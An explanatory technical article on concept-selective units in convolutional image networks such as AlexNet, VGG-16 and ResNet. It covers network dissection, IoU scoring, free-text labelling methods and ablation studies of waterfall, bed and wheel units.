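# Units selective for wheels, water and other concepts in convolutional image networks, and the classes they help recognise

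## What is a unit in an image network, and what does it mean to call it selective?

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through layers of small numerical filters to produce a score for each label it can assign. Training sets the filters' values using a large collection of images that people have labelled. After training, some filters respond mainly to one thing that a person can name, such as wheels, water or beds, even where no label names that thing. The main studies of such filters date from 2015 to 2020 and cover four networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet. A later design, the transformer, has replaced convolutional networks for some tasks.

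Researchers study two questions about these filters that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a filter's responses match a concept, such as being high where there is a wheel and low where there is none. The second is whether the network relies on that filter to recognise a class such as school bus. Because of how the network is built, answering the first question does not answer the second.

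### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of numbers called weights. VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, introduced, has filters 3 pixels wide and 3 high, so a filter in its first layer has 27 weights (nine positions times three colours) plus one further number, the bias. To apply the filter at one position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds the bias. A function called ReLU, for rectified linear unit, then turns any negative result into zero and leaves positive results alone:

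activation at position *p* = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ *x*ⱼ(*p*))

where *b* is the bias, the *w*ⱼ are the weights and the *x*ⱼ(*p*) are the input values under the filter at that position. The network repeats the calculation across the whole image with the same weights, and the resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map. A filter that gives a high value for a vertical edge at the top left gives the same value for the same edge at the bottom right.

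A unit is one such filter together with its feature map. Papers also call it a channel, a feature map or a neuron. The term "neuron" can mislead, because a unit outputs a grid of numbers for each image, not a single number.

The second layer applies its filters to the feature maps of the first. VGG-16 has 64 units in its first layer, so each filter in the second has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The last convolutional layers have 512 units each, and a filter there uses 4,608 weights to combine the 512 maps of the layer below. Max pooling between some of the layers keeps only the largest activation in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of every map. Five rounds of pooling shrink VGG-16's maps from 224 positions on a side to 7. Each layer also widens the receptive field, the patch of the original image that can affect one activation. Two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters cover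 5 × 5 pixels, three cover 7 × 7, and pooling speeds up the growth. A first-layer unit's receptive field is only 3 × 3 pixels, so it can respond to an edge or a colour but is too small to respond to a wheel.

After the last pooling step, VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The first two layers have 4,096 outputs each, and the third has 1,000, one for each class (a label the network can assign to an image). The softmax function then converts these 1,000 scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the network outputs the class with the largest number.

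A unit can be selective for a concept without affecting how the network classifies images. A unit in a late convolutional layer influences the output only through the weights that later layers apply to it. If those weights were all zero, removing the unit would not change how the network classifies any vehicle, even if the unit matched wheels perfectly. Large weights can let the unit raise the scores of some classes and lower those of others. The unit's feature map doesn't show how large these weights are.

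Training sets the weights, starting in the simplest case from random numbers. Each step compares the network's scores with the correct labels for a batch of images, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Simonyan and Zisserman took 370,000 such steps with 256 images in each. The class label is the only information supplied about what an image contains, so a picture labelled "ambulance" comes with no note that it has wheels in it, or where they are.

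### The networks and the datasets

AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the main image-recognition competition of 2012. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and in a widely used version the convolutional layers contain 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units. The last convolutional layer, conv5, produces maps of 13 × 13 positions, and many of the selective units in the literature come from it. VGG-16 follows the same plan, with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

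*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers with weights. Its building blocks, called Inception modules, run filters of several sizes on the same input and stack the resulting maps into one layer. Near the end, GoogLeNet averages each map into a single number, whereas AlexNet and VGG-16 use large fully connected layers. A year later, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, or residual network. Its blocks of layers learn a correction to their input instead of a wholly new output, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. The studies of single units often use ResNet-18, a small version named for its 18 convolutional and fully connected layers. Its layers widen from 64 units to 512, followed by an averaging step and one fully connected layer, according to the layer-by-layer description in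 *Learn2Mix* (2024).

Researchers usually train these networks on ImageNet or Places. The competition version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, most of them objects and animals, while Places consists of scenes. For *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) downloaded tens of millions of photographs by searching for the names of environments, such as "cliff" or "bedroom", and paid workers to check whether each one matched its search term. The standard benchmark drawn from this collection, Places365, has 365 scene classes and 1,803,460 training images. ImageNet treats an elevator as an object, whereas Places has separate classes for the elevator's door, interior and lobby, depending on where the observer stands. Each photograph in Places has a scene label but no list of its contents, so the collection is useful for testing whether a network develops object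 units without being trained to recognise objects.

### Inspecting a unit through its top images

A human reader can learn almost nothing from the 4,608 weights of a late filter, so researchers usually inspect a unit by running a large set of images through the network, ranking them by how strongly each activates the unit, and looking at the first few. Because the feature map preserves position, they can also enlarge it to the size of the photograph and black out everything except the area where the activation is high. If, for example, the remaining area shows a bed in all nine of the top images, they call the unit a "bed unit".

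Zhou, Khosla and colleagues carried out this kind of inspection systematically in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014; conference paper 2015). They compared two AlexNet networks, each trained from scratch on one image collection. The first, an existing network from Yangqing Jia's open-source Caffe software, was trained on ImageNet's object labels. The second was trained on 2.4 million photographs from an earlier version of Places with 205 scene classes. On their own tasks, the first classified 57.4% of test images correctly and the second 50.0%. The researchers then ran about 200,000 images, roughly half scenes and half objects, through both networks and kept the ones that activated each unit most.

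To find out which part of an image drove a unit, a patch 11 pixels square was placed over the image at about 5,000 positions in turn, and the change in the unit's activation was recorded each time. For units at the end of the scene network's convolutional layers, the area that affected activation was on average 72 pixels across, although the network's layout allows 195. Late units therefore respond to much smaller areas than their position in the network suggests, which makes them easier to name.

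Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, named the units. For each unit, they saw 60 top images, cropped to the active regions. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from colours and simple lines to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, while later layers had more for objects. Surprisingly, the network trained on scenes had more object units than the network trained on objects.

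Among the 256 units of the scene network's last pooling layer (which has one map for each unit of conv5), 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. No label used to train the scene network named lamps or beds. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs, which is less remarkable because many of its classes are dog breeds. Zhou and colleagues compared two explanations for why the scene network had units for some objects and not others, using a separate set of scene photographs in which people had outlined every object. The number of units that responded to an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling one scene class from the rest. Training on scenes therefore seems to favour objects that help distinguish scene classes.

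The survey names each unit from 60 images out of 200,000, or 0.03% of the set, so a name describes only the very top of the unit's range. Of the 256 units, 115 did not detect any object, and the paper acknowledges that textures or parts may also contribute to recognition. The results are also better evidence of what units match than of what the network relies on. One experiment that does address reliance deleted pieces of correctly classified photographs for as long as the network kept giving the right answer. The bed was among the remaining pieces in 87% of the bedrooms, compared with 28% for the wall, so the network evidently needs the bed in the picture. The experiment cannot show which units carry the information about the bed, or whether any single unit is indispensable, because it removes parts of the image and leaves the network whole.

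### Selective for a class, or for a concept

In this literature, a concept is any visual category that a person can name and mark in an image, such as an object, a part, a material or a colour. A concept may or may not also be one of the classes. Waterfall is both a concept and a class. It is one of the 365 scene classes of Places, and it appears with fountain, river and lake in a list of 150 labels for marking regions of images, available from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data. A unit that responds to falling water will be active mostly on images of the class "waterfall", so it will look selective whether one measures by concept or by class.

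The line between a concept and a class is harder to draw for wheels. ImageNet's *browse synsets* page, the official list of the 1,000 classes, includes "car wheel", "paddlewheel", "pinwheel" and "potter's wheel", but no class for wheels in general. The wheels that matter most for recognition are spread over dozens of vehicle classes, from ambulance and school bus to mountain bike, tricycle and horse cart. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a wheel unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. It is fair to call this a unit for a part that many classes share, but it is less clear that it emerged without any label for wheels, since the label "car wheel" may have helped to produce it. The bed unit that the same paper reports in a network trained on Places is a clearer example of a unit for an unlabelled concept, because Places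 labels rooms and not their furniture.

To measure selectivity for classes, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed an index from neuroscience. For each image they average the unit's activation over its whole feature map, and then they average over all images of a class, which gives one mean per class. The class selectivity index is

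(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest of the class means and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 on waterfall images and 0.5 on the rest. Its index is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit active on one class only scores 1.

The index leaves out a lot of information. For example, a unit can have a high index even if it responds strongly to many classes. Suppose a wheel unit averages 3.0 on each of 50 vehicle classes out of 1,000 and 0.5 on the other 950. The mean over all classes except the highest is only 0.62, so the index is 0.66, slightly below that of the waterfall unit. In the 2018 paper, Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the index separately for every class, using that class in place of the highest one. The wheel unit would then have an index of 0.66 for each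 of the 50 vehicle classes and slightly below zero for the rest.

In the second case, a small wheel produces an activation of 20 at four of the 169 positions in a conv5 map and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.47. A faint activation of 0.5 across the entire image has a slightly higher average. Because the class index discards location before making any comparison, it cannot distinguish a strong, localized response to a wheel from a weak response across the whole image.

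Concept selectivity depends on where in an image a unit is active. A unit is selective for wheels if its activation is high on the parts of images that show wheels and low on the other parts, whatever the class of the image. Network dissection, a method from 2017, measures this by comparing the unit's strongest activations with the areas that someone has marked as wheels. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features of this kind, but they suggest that their results may extend to it because they consider a class to be a very abstract feature. The wheel unit is a reason for caution about extending the results, because wheels appear in several classes and their class selectivity index contrasts classes with one another.

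Both measures describe what a unit responds to. Testing whether the network relies on the unit requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, in which researchers set the unit's output to zero on every image, without retraining the network, and measure how much its accuracy falls.

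## How is a unit matched to a concept such as water?

Naming units by hand takes several paid workers for each unit, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a calculation. It treats each unit as a rough tool for outlining a concept in photographs, and measures how closely the unit's outlines match those people have drawn for that concept. It repeats the comparison for more than a thousand concepts and names the unit after the one that matches best.

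### From marked images to a label

The calculation needs images in which people have marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset". It contains 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Water counts as an object and wheel as a part. Most labels apply to specific pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program assigned every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

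The researchers run all these images through the trained network, without changing its weights, and record the unit's activation at every position of every image. They set the unit's threshold at the value its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Each unit has its own threshold because an activation of 10 may be ordinary for one unit and extreme for another.

The unit's map is much coarser than the photograph: one position in AlexNet's conv5 stands for about 0.6% of the image. To compare the map with the marked pixels, the researchers enlarge it and fill the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values (bilinear interpolation). The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's region. They then compute the intersection over union, or IoU, of this region and the region marked with a concept:

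IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Both counts are totalled over the whole collection before the division, so each pair of unit and concept gets one number. The number is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. In the 2017 version, the counts leave out images that have no labels of the concept's kind. For example, a wheel is labelled as a part, so a street photograph with no part labels doesn't count against a wheel unit, even if wheels are visible in it.

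Suppose a unit's region takes up 1% of all pixels, water takes up 4%, and the two overlap on 0.8%. Together they cover 1 + 4 − 0.8 = 4.2% of pixels, so the IoU is 0.8 / 4.2, or 0.19. That looks low for a unit whose region is 80% water, but the region contains only a fifth of all the water, and IoU falls with both the water outside the region and anything else inside it.

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, even if another concept fills more of the unit's region. If some of the water in the example also had the label "sea", and sea covered 1.5% of all pixels and its overlap with the unit's region covered 0.5%, the IoU for sea would be 0.5 / (1 + 1.5 − 0.5), or 0.25. The unit would get the label "sea", although only half of its region is sea and four fifths is water.

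A unit counts as a "detector" of the concept it matches best if the IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is a convention, and Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units pass but leave the ranking of networks stable. The word "detector" overstates the units' accuracy, since Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that units with such labels have low hit rates and high false-alarm rates when used to classify objects. A high IoU also doesn't show whether the network relies on the unit.

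The label also depends on the 0.5% threshold. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied it between 0.25% and 4%. At looser settings, more units received labels for colours and textures. Two units, one matching paintings and the other horses at 0.5%, were both labelled brown. At tighter settings, some object labels disappeared. A unit can thus match horses at its highest activations and brown things over a wider range, and neither label is a mistake.

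In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later loosened the method's threshold to the top 1% of activations and replaced the hand-marked images with a segmentation model, a second network trained to outline concepts. The model can mark 1,825 concepts in any photograph, so the researchers could score a Places365 network on photographs from Places365 itself. More than a thousand of these concepts are crude parts, such as the top or left half of each object. The segmentation model's own mean IoU is only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so when a unit's region differs from the model's outline of a wheel, the outline may be wrong.

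### The area of a concept limits its score

An IoU can reach 1 only if the unit's region and the concept have the same area. The threshold fixes the area of the unit's region in advance, whatever the concept. Let *u* be the unit's share of all pixels and *c* the concept's share. The two regions can have at most the smaller of these shares in common, and in that case they jointly cover exactly the larger, so

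highest possible IoU = min(*u*, *c*) / max(*u*, *c*)

In the example, water covers 4% of pixels. A unit whose 1% region contained only water would get the maximum score of 1/4, or 0.25, and the unit that scored 0.19 got about three quarters of that. Under the 2017 threshold of 0.5%, the maximum for water would be 0.125.

The score is also limited for small concepts, because a unit's region covers more pixels than the concept does. Suppose wheels covered 0.02% of pixels. Even if a unit responded to every wheel more strongly than to anything else, its region would still cover 0.5% of pixels, most of them outside wheels. The unit would score at most 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. A detector must score more than 0.04, so no unit could qualify. With the 2020 threshold, the maximum score would be 0.02.

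For any unit to pass in the 2017 version, a concept must cover more than about 0.02% and less than about 12.5% of pixels. In the 2020 version, the bounds are 0.04% and 25%. The 2017 bounds are approximate because the counts include only images with labels of the concept's kind, and a unit's region may take up more or less than 0.5% of those images.

A wheel unit with a lower IoU than a water unit may therefore be the closer match. If wheels occupy 0.1% of pixels and the threshold is 1%, a wheel unit's IoU cannot exceed 0.10. A wheel unit with an IoU of 0.09 covers about nine tenths of the marked wheel area, whereas the water unit with an IoU of 0.19 covers a fifth of the water. However, about nine tenths of this wheel unit's region is not wheel. Those pixels may be weak responses that the threshold included or strong responses to something else, and the IoU is the same in both cases.

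Coarse maps further lower the scores of wheel units. A wheel that takes up 0.2% of a photograph is smaller than one position of AlexNet's conv5 map, so the enlarged response spills over the edge of the wheel. Scores are easiest to compare between units with the same label, measured on the same images and with the same threshold. Comparing wheel units fairly with water units also requires the area of both concepts, to see how close each score comes to its limit.

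### The scores of actual water and wheel units

MIT CSAIL, where the method began, published the labels and scores of whole layers. Its *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists several conv5 units labelled "water" in an AlexNet partway through training on Places. Units 64 and 30 score 0.11, unit 96 scores 0.04 and unit 117 scores 0.03, so anyone making a claim about a water unit in this network has to specify which one. In a later snapshot of the same network, reported in *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, unit 64 still scores 0.11 but unit 117 has fallen to 0.02. A car unit in the same layer scores 0.19.

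Wheel units appear as early as conv3, a middle layer. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places together, MIT CSAIL's *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* labels two conv3 units "wheel", with scores of 0.09 and 0.05. The water unit in that layer scores 0.05. A unit with a region of 0.5% can score 0.09 only if wheels cover at least 0.045% of the images counted, so wheels are more common in Broden than the 0.02% used in the example.

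The concept that best matches a unit can still be a poor match. MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers a network trained without human labels, in which the best match for unit 170 is "wheel", with an IoU of 0.02. That is below the 0.04 threshold, so the unit does not count as a wheel detector, though a reader who saw only the label could easily take it for one.

For comparison, the best train unit that Bau and colleagues found in a ResNet-152 trained on Places365 has an IoU of 0.293, and the best house unit in VGG-16 has 0.070. The scores also depend on the version of the method. Unit 151 of VGG-16, an airplane unit, scored 0.150 in 2017. It is probably the same unit as unit 150 in the 2020 version, counted from zero, which scored 0.090. A unit with a low IoU can still be useful. A simple threshold on the peak activation of unit 150 separated the two airplane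 classes of ImageNet from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

### How well the labels agree with human judgement

Bau and colleagues tested the 2017 labels on an AlexNet trained on the 205-class version of Places. Raters saw 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In conv5, people could give a valid description of 194 of the 256 units. For those units, the raters accepted 71% of network dissection's labels and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In conv1, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden's colour and texture labels don't describe well what the earliest units respond to.

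Acceptance rates for conv5 labels vary widely by kind of concept. In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, raters accepted 75% of the labels on both object and part units, but only 39% on texture units, for which they accepted 96% of human descriptions. A label such as "water" or "wheel" therefore deserves more trust than one such as "swirly".

Some of the mismatches come from the choice of words. The method labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and it labelled another "chequered" where people had written "windows". The second unit may respond to a pattern that windows and chessboards share, in which case both names are too narrow. For a wheel unit in conv5 of the ImageNet network, the computed label and the human description agree.

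Using a fixed list of concepts also produces predictable errors. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the method cannot label a unit that matches the corner of a room as "room corner", because Broden has no entry for that concept. A unit for the legs of wooden stools may score badly on "chair" because it matches something narrower. The method would also miss a concept that several units represent jointly, since it scores each unit separately.

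### Which concepts have units

Zhou, Bau and Torralba report in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* that water is the most frequent object label in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The most frequent object label is airplane in a ResNet trained on Places and dog in both networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the number of units in each network that pass the cut-off for some object.

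| Network | Training images | Units with an object label | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

In both AlexNet and ResNet, training on scenes produces units that match a wider range of objects, which supports the earlier result from human naming. The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object units than the one trained on Places, but more of them share labels. ResNet's last convolutional layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's, so it has more chances to match a concept. Per unit, the AlexNet trained on Places covers more different objects (40 from 256 units) than the ResNet trained on Places (84 from 2,048). Bau and colleagues rank ResNet first and AlexNet last by the number of different concepts, but such rankings partly reflect the number of units in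 the layer.

The concepts matched to a network's units depend on what the network had to distinguish during training. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour units in a network trained to add colour to grey photographs, which makes sense because its input has no colours. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365. One unit's label changed from white dogs to "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their old concept. Many of the others changed to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, so a water unit may previously have matched something that only looked like water.

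Bau and colleagues' 2020 study of VGG-16 trained on Places365 is the fullest account of a single network. In the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, they found units for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, they found units for 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of objects peaks in conv5_3 and the number of parts in conv5_1, though the peak in parts rests on a difference of only three concepts.

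The limit on IoU affects these counts too, because it keeps the scores of small concepts down and many parts are small. If a layer has few units labelled with parts, it may have few units for parts, or it may have such units that score below 0.04. The counts alone are not enough to tell which. Comparing layers is safer than comparing objects with parts, because the concepts stay the same.

The concept labels seem to depend on the individual units. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's conv5 units with random mixtures of those units, and the number of matched concepts fell by 80%.

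### Names in free text

Later methods don't require marked regions, and some don't require a fixed list of concepts. MILAN, from 2022, gives a captioning model the image regions that most activate a unit. It chooses a description that is probable for these regions but improbable for images in general, which is meant to prevent generic captions. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to rate how well each phrase in a long list fits the images that activate the unit, and picks the best fit. INVERT, also from 2023, looks for the label that best separates images with high activations from images with low ones. Other methods keep the fixed list of concepts but combine them with logical operators.

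CLIP-Dissect can match a unit to any phrase, but it uses one number per image and so discards the position of the response. A wheel unit and a car unit will have many of the same top images, so they are harder to tell apart without positions. Researchers also cannot check a free-form description with an IoU, because it has no marked region to compare with the unit's response.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed a test of how well a phrase describes a unit, which works for any phrase. They use a text-to-image model to generate pictures of the phrase, typically 50. They run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and average the unit's activation map into one number for each image. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. A perfect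 description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.5. A second score is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on networks' final outputs, where the right name is known because each output belongs to one class. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested descriptions of 50 randomly chosen units near the end of each of six networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the average AUC was 0.94 for INVERT, 0.92 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.65 for MILAN. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the averages were 0.96, 0.95 and 0.44, so MILAN's descriptions were at chance level.

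INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by the same measure that the test uses. On the second score, CLIP-Dissect did best in both ResNet-50 networks. MILAN's result is harder to judge because its descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which a text-to-image model cannot draw reliably. A vague but true description would therefore fail too, so the low scores do not prove that MILAN's descriptions are false, although vague names are of little help for most uses. All the methods do worse in early layers than in late ones.

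A high score does not prove that the name is right, because the test measures only whether pictures of the named thing activate the unit. A unit named "water" might respond just as strongly to something unrelated in 5% of the control photographs. Its AUC could still be 0.95 or more, because the generated pictures of water would outrank the other 95%. A name that is too narrow can also score well. For a general water unit, "waterfall" would score about as well as "water", because pictures of waterfalls would activate the unit too.

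## What happens when the waterfall unit or the wheel unit is removed?

In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 from scratch, on ImageNet and on Places365. They then removed units one at a time, setting all of a unit's weights and its bias to zero, and measured accuracy for each class separately on validation images held back from training.

Removing a unit sets its output to zero, which is a normal value for the next layer to receive because ReLU also produces zeros in an intact network. With the waterfall unit removed, the later layers receive roughly what the intact unit would output for a photograph of a kitchen. The resulting mistakes are therefore unlikely to come from an input that the later layers did not receive during training.

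The study reports two measures. The class accuracy drop is the percentage of a class's images that the intact network classifies correctly, minus the percentage that the damaged network classifies correctly. The overall accuracy drop is the same difference over all images. Every class has the same number of validation images, so with *K* classes

overall accuracy drop = (1/*K*) × (sum of the *K* class accuracy drops)

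ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so one image changes class accuracy by 2 percentage points. For Places365, Zhou and colleagues report 200 images per class, but Bau and colleagues report 100 (36,500 in total), so one image changes class accuracy by either half a point or one point.

### Waterfalls, beds and wheels

In the AlexNet trained on Places365, removing the waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. Accuracy also fell on "fountain" and "hot spring". Images in these two classes show water but usually no waterfall, so the network seems to use the unit to recognise other classes besides "waterfall".

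The bed unit is unit 115 of conv5 in the same kind of network. Removing it lowered accuracy by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 points on "bedroom", while overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%. Youth hostels often have several beds in a room, which may explain the larger drop, but the study does not test this.

The bed unit also shows that a network can rely heavily on a concept without relying as heavily on one unit. The 2014 scene network could not recognise most bedroom photographs without the bed, yet when the bed unit was removed from a similar network, the bedroom class lost only 15 points. Some information about beds must reach the output through other units.

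The wheel unit belongs to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The three classes that lost the most accuracy without it all contain objects with wheels as an important part, which fits the idea of a unit for a part that many classes share. Another unit in that network responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it mainly reduced accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Ambulances and tow trucks often have lettering on their sides, so a vehicle class can also depend on units that have nothing to do with wheels.

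Zhou and colleagues chose these examples and judged by eye that the classes that lost accuracy fit the images that activate each unit. Accuracy rose slightly for a few classes after a removal, and those had no evident connection with the unit.

### Why overall accuracy hardly changes

Overall accuracy alone would make the waterfall unit seem unimportant. A loss of 50 points on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 50 / 365, or 0.14 points. Even a drop from 100% to zero on one class would lower it by only 0.27 points on Places365 and 0.1 points on ImageNet.

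The same formula shows how widely the damage from removing the bed unit spreads. An overall drop of 0.2 points means that the changes in class accuracy add up to a loss of 0.2 × 365, or 73 points. Youth hostel and bedroom account for 38 of these, and the other 35 are the net result of small losses and gains in the remaining 363 classes. Because the two overall accuracies are rounded, the true total could be anywhere from about 37 to 110 points, which is small either way.

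Zhou and colleagues compared the units in a layer by the largest accuracy drop that removing each one caused in any single class. In conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places365, this drop was over 10 points for more than half of the 256 units, and the largest was 50 points. In the three layers they plotted, removing a unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

These results are consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, who measured overall accuracy and found that units with high class selectivity were no more important than others. Zhou and colleagues found the same for overall accuracy, but a different pattern for the class whose accuracy fell most.

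### Could the drops be due to chance?

Picking the worst-hit class creates a statistical problem. Removing any unit changes the scores slightly, which is enough to change the network's answer on some borderline images. Among hundreds of classes, one is bound to lose several correct answers by chance, and the largest class accuracy drop is the drop for that class.

Suppose that removing a unit turned a random 4% of all images from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. With 100 images per class, the worst-hit of 365 classes would typically lose about 8 points. On ImageNet, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the worst-hit class would typically lose 12 to 14 points. A drop of just over 10 points in some class is therefore not much evidence that a unit is specialised, and the finding that more than half the units cause such a drop is weaker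 evidence than it seems.

The losses from removing the waterfall and bed units are much harder to explain by chance. At 50 and 23 points, they are far larger than chance would produce in the example. Chance losses would also affect classes regardless of their content, so it is unlikely that removing the waterfall unit would happen to impair recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control for the layer as a whole in which they removed random directions instead of units. At each position of an image, conv5 outputs 256 numbers, one per unit. They applied a random rotation, which replaces these with 256 new numbers, each a weighted combination of all the original ones. Reversing the rotation restores the original numbers exactly, so the rotation alone doesn't affect accuracy. To remove a direction, they set one of the new numbers to zero before reversing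 the rotation.

A random direction includes a little of every unit. Setting it to zero removes, on average, only 1/256 of the waterfall unit's response, along with similarly small parts of the others. If the network's information about waterfalls is concentrated in one unit, removing a random direction should not hurt the waterfall class much. The comparison is also fair because a rotation does not change the sum of the squared activations, so a random direction accounts, on average, for as much of that sum as a unit does.

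The researchers found the largest drop in accuracy on any single class for each unit and each random direction, then sorted each set from high to low. The drops were larger for units than for random directions, both in conv5 of AlexNet and in the last group of convolutional layers in ResNet-18. Picking the worst class cannot alone explain this difference, because the researchers did so for both sets. The gap in overall accuracy was so small that they magnified it a thousandfold in the graphs. The study shows the comparison only as curves and doesn't count the units that exceed chance, so it is better evidence about the layer than about any particular unit with a drop of 10 or 12 points.

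### Training can spread the information out

The way a network is trained partly determines how much a class depends on one unit. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet on Places365 with dropout in conv5, switching off a random half of the layer's units for each batch of training images. A network that depended on one waterfall unit would fail to recognise waterfalls in about half the batches, so training favours spreading the information over several units.

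For all conv5 units, the largest drops in class accuracy became much smaller, and network dissection found far fewer units that matched a concept. Overall accuracy was 2 points lower than without this dropout. The drops in conv4, one layer earlier, became larger, which suggests that some of the specialisation moved there.

Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a common mean and spread during training, also reduced the drops, this time with similar overall accuracy. A network can therefore recognise waterfalls well without any one waterfall unit being indispensable. ResNets use batch normalization throughout, so a result from the plain AlexNet, such as the 50-point loss for waterfalls, may overstate how much one unit matters in a later network.

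### Removing several units at once

A unit's concept may matter for recognising a class even if removing that unit barely lowers accuracy, because another unit may supply the same information. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed units in a greedy sequence. For a given class, they first removed the conv5 unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most, then the unit whose removal lowered it most further, and so on. Repeating the search after each removal can reveal a unit that matters only once its substitute is gone.

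Removing five units in this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, averaged over all the classes of Places365, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. For some classes, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of units at random had almost no effect. The waterfall unit is an extreme case, since removing it alone lowered accuracy more than removing five carefully chosen units did for an average class.

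The averages may be somewhat too high if the same images were used to choose the units and to measure the damage, and the study does not mention using separate ones. The search would then favour units whose removal happened to flip the classification of borderline images in that set. Comparing with random units does not correct for this, because the random units were not chosen for the damage they caused.

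### Ski resorts in VGG-16

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 study of VGG-16 trained on Places365. Unlike the greedy method, theirs ranked the 512 units of conv5_3 only once, by how much removing each unit alone hurt recognition of a class on training images. They then measured the effect of removing groups of units on validation images.

They also measured accuracy in a different way. For each class, they treated the task as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a ski resort, and gave the two answers equal weight:

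balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of ski resort images answered "yes" + share of other images answered "no")

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to images that show a ski resort and images that don't. This matters because only one validation image in 365 shows a ski resort. A network that labelled every image "not a ski resort" would be right on 99.7% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

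The four most important units for recognising ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the results of removing these four units and of removing larger groups.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Balanced accuracy on ski resort | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
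| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

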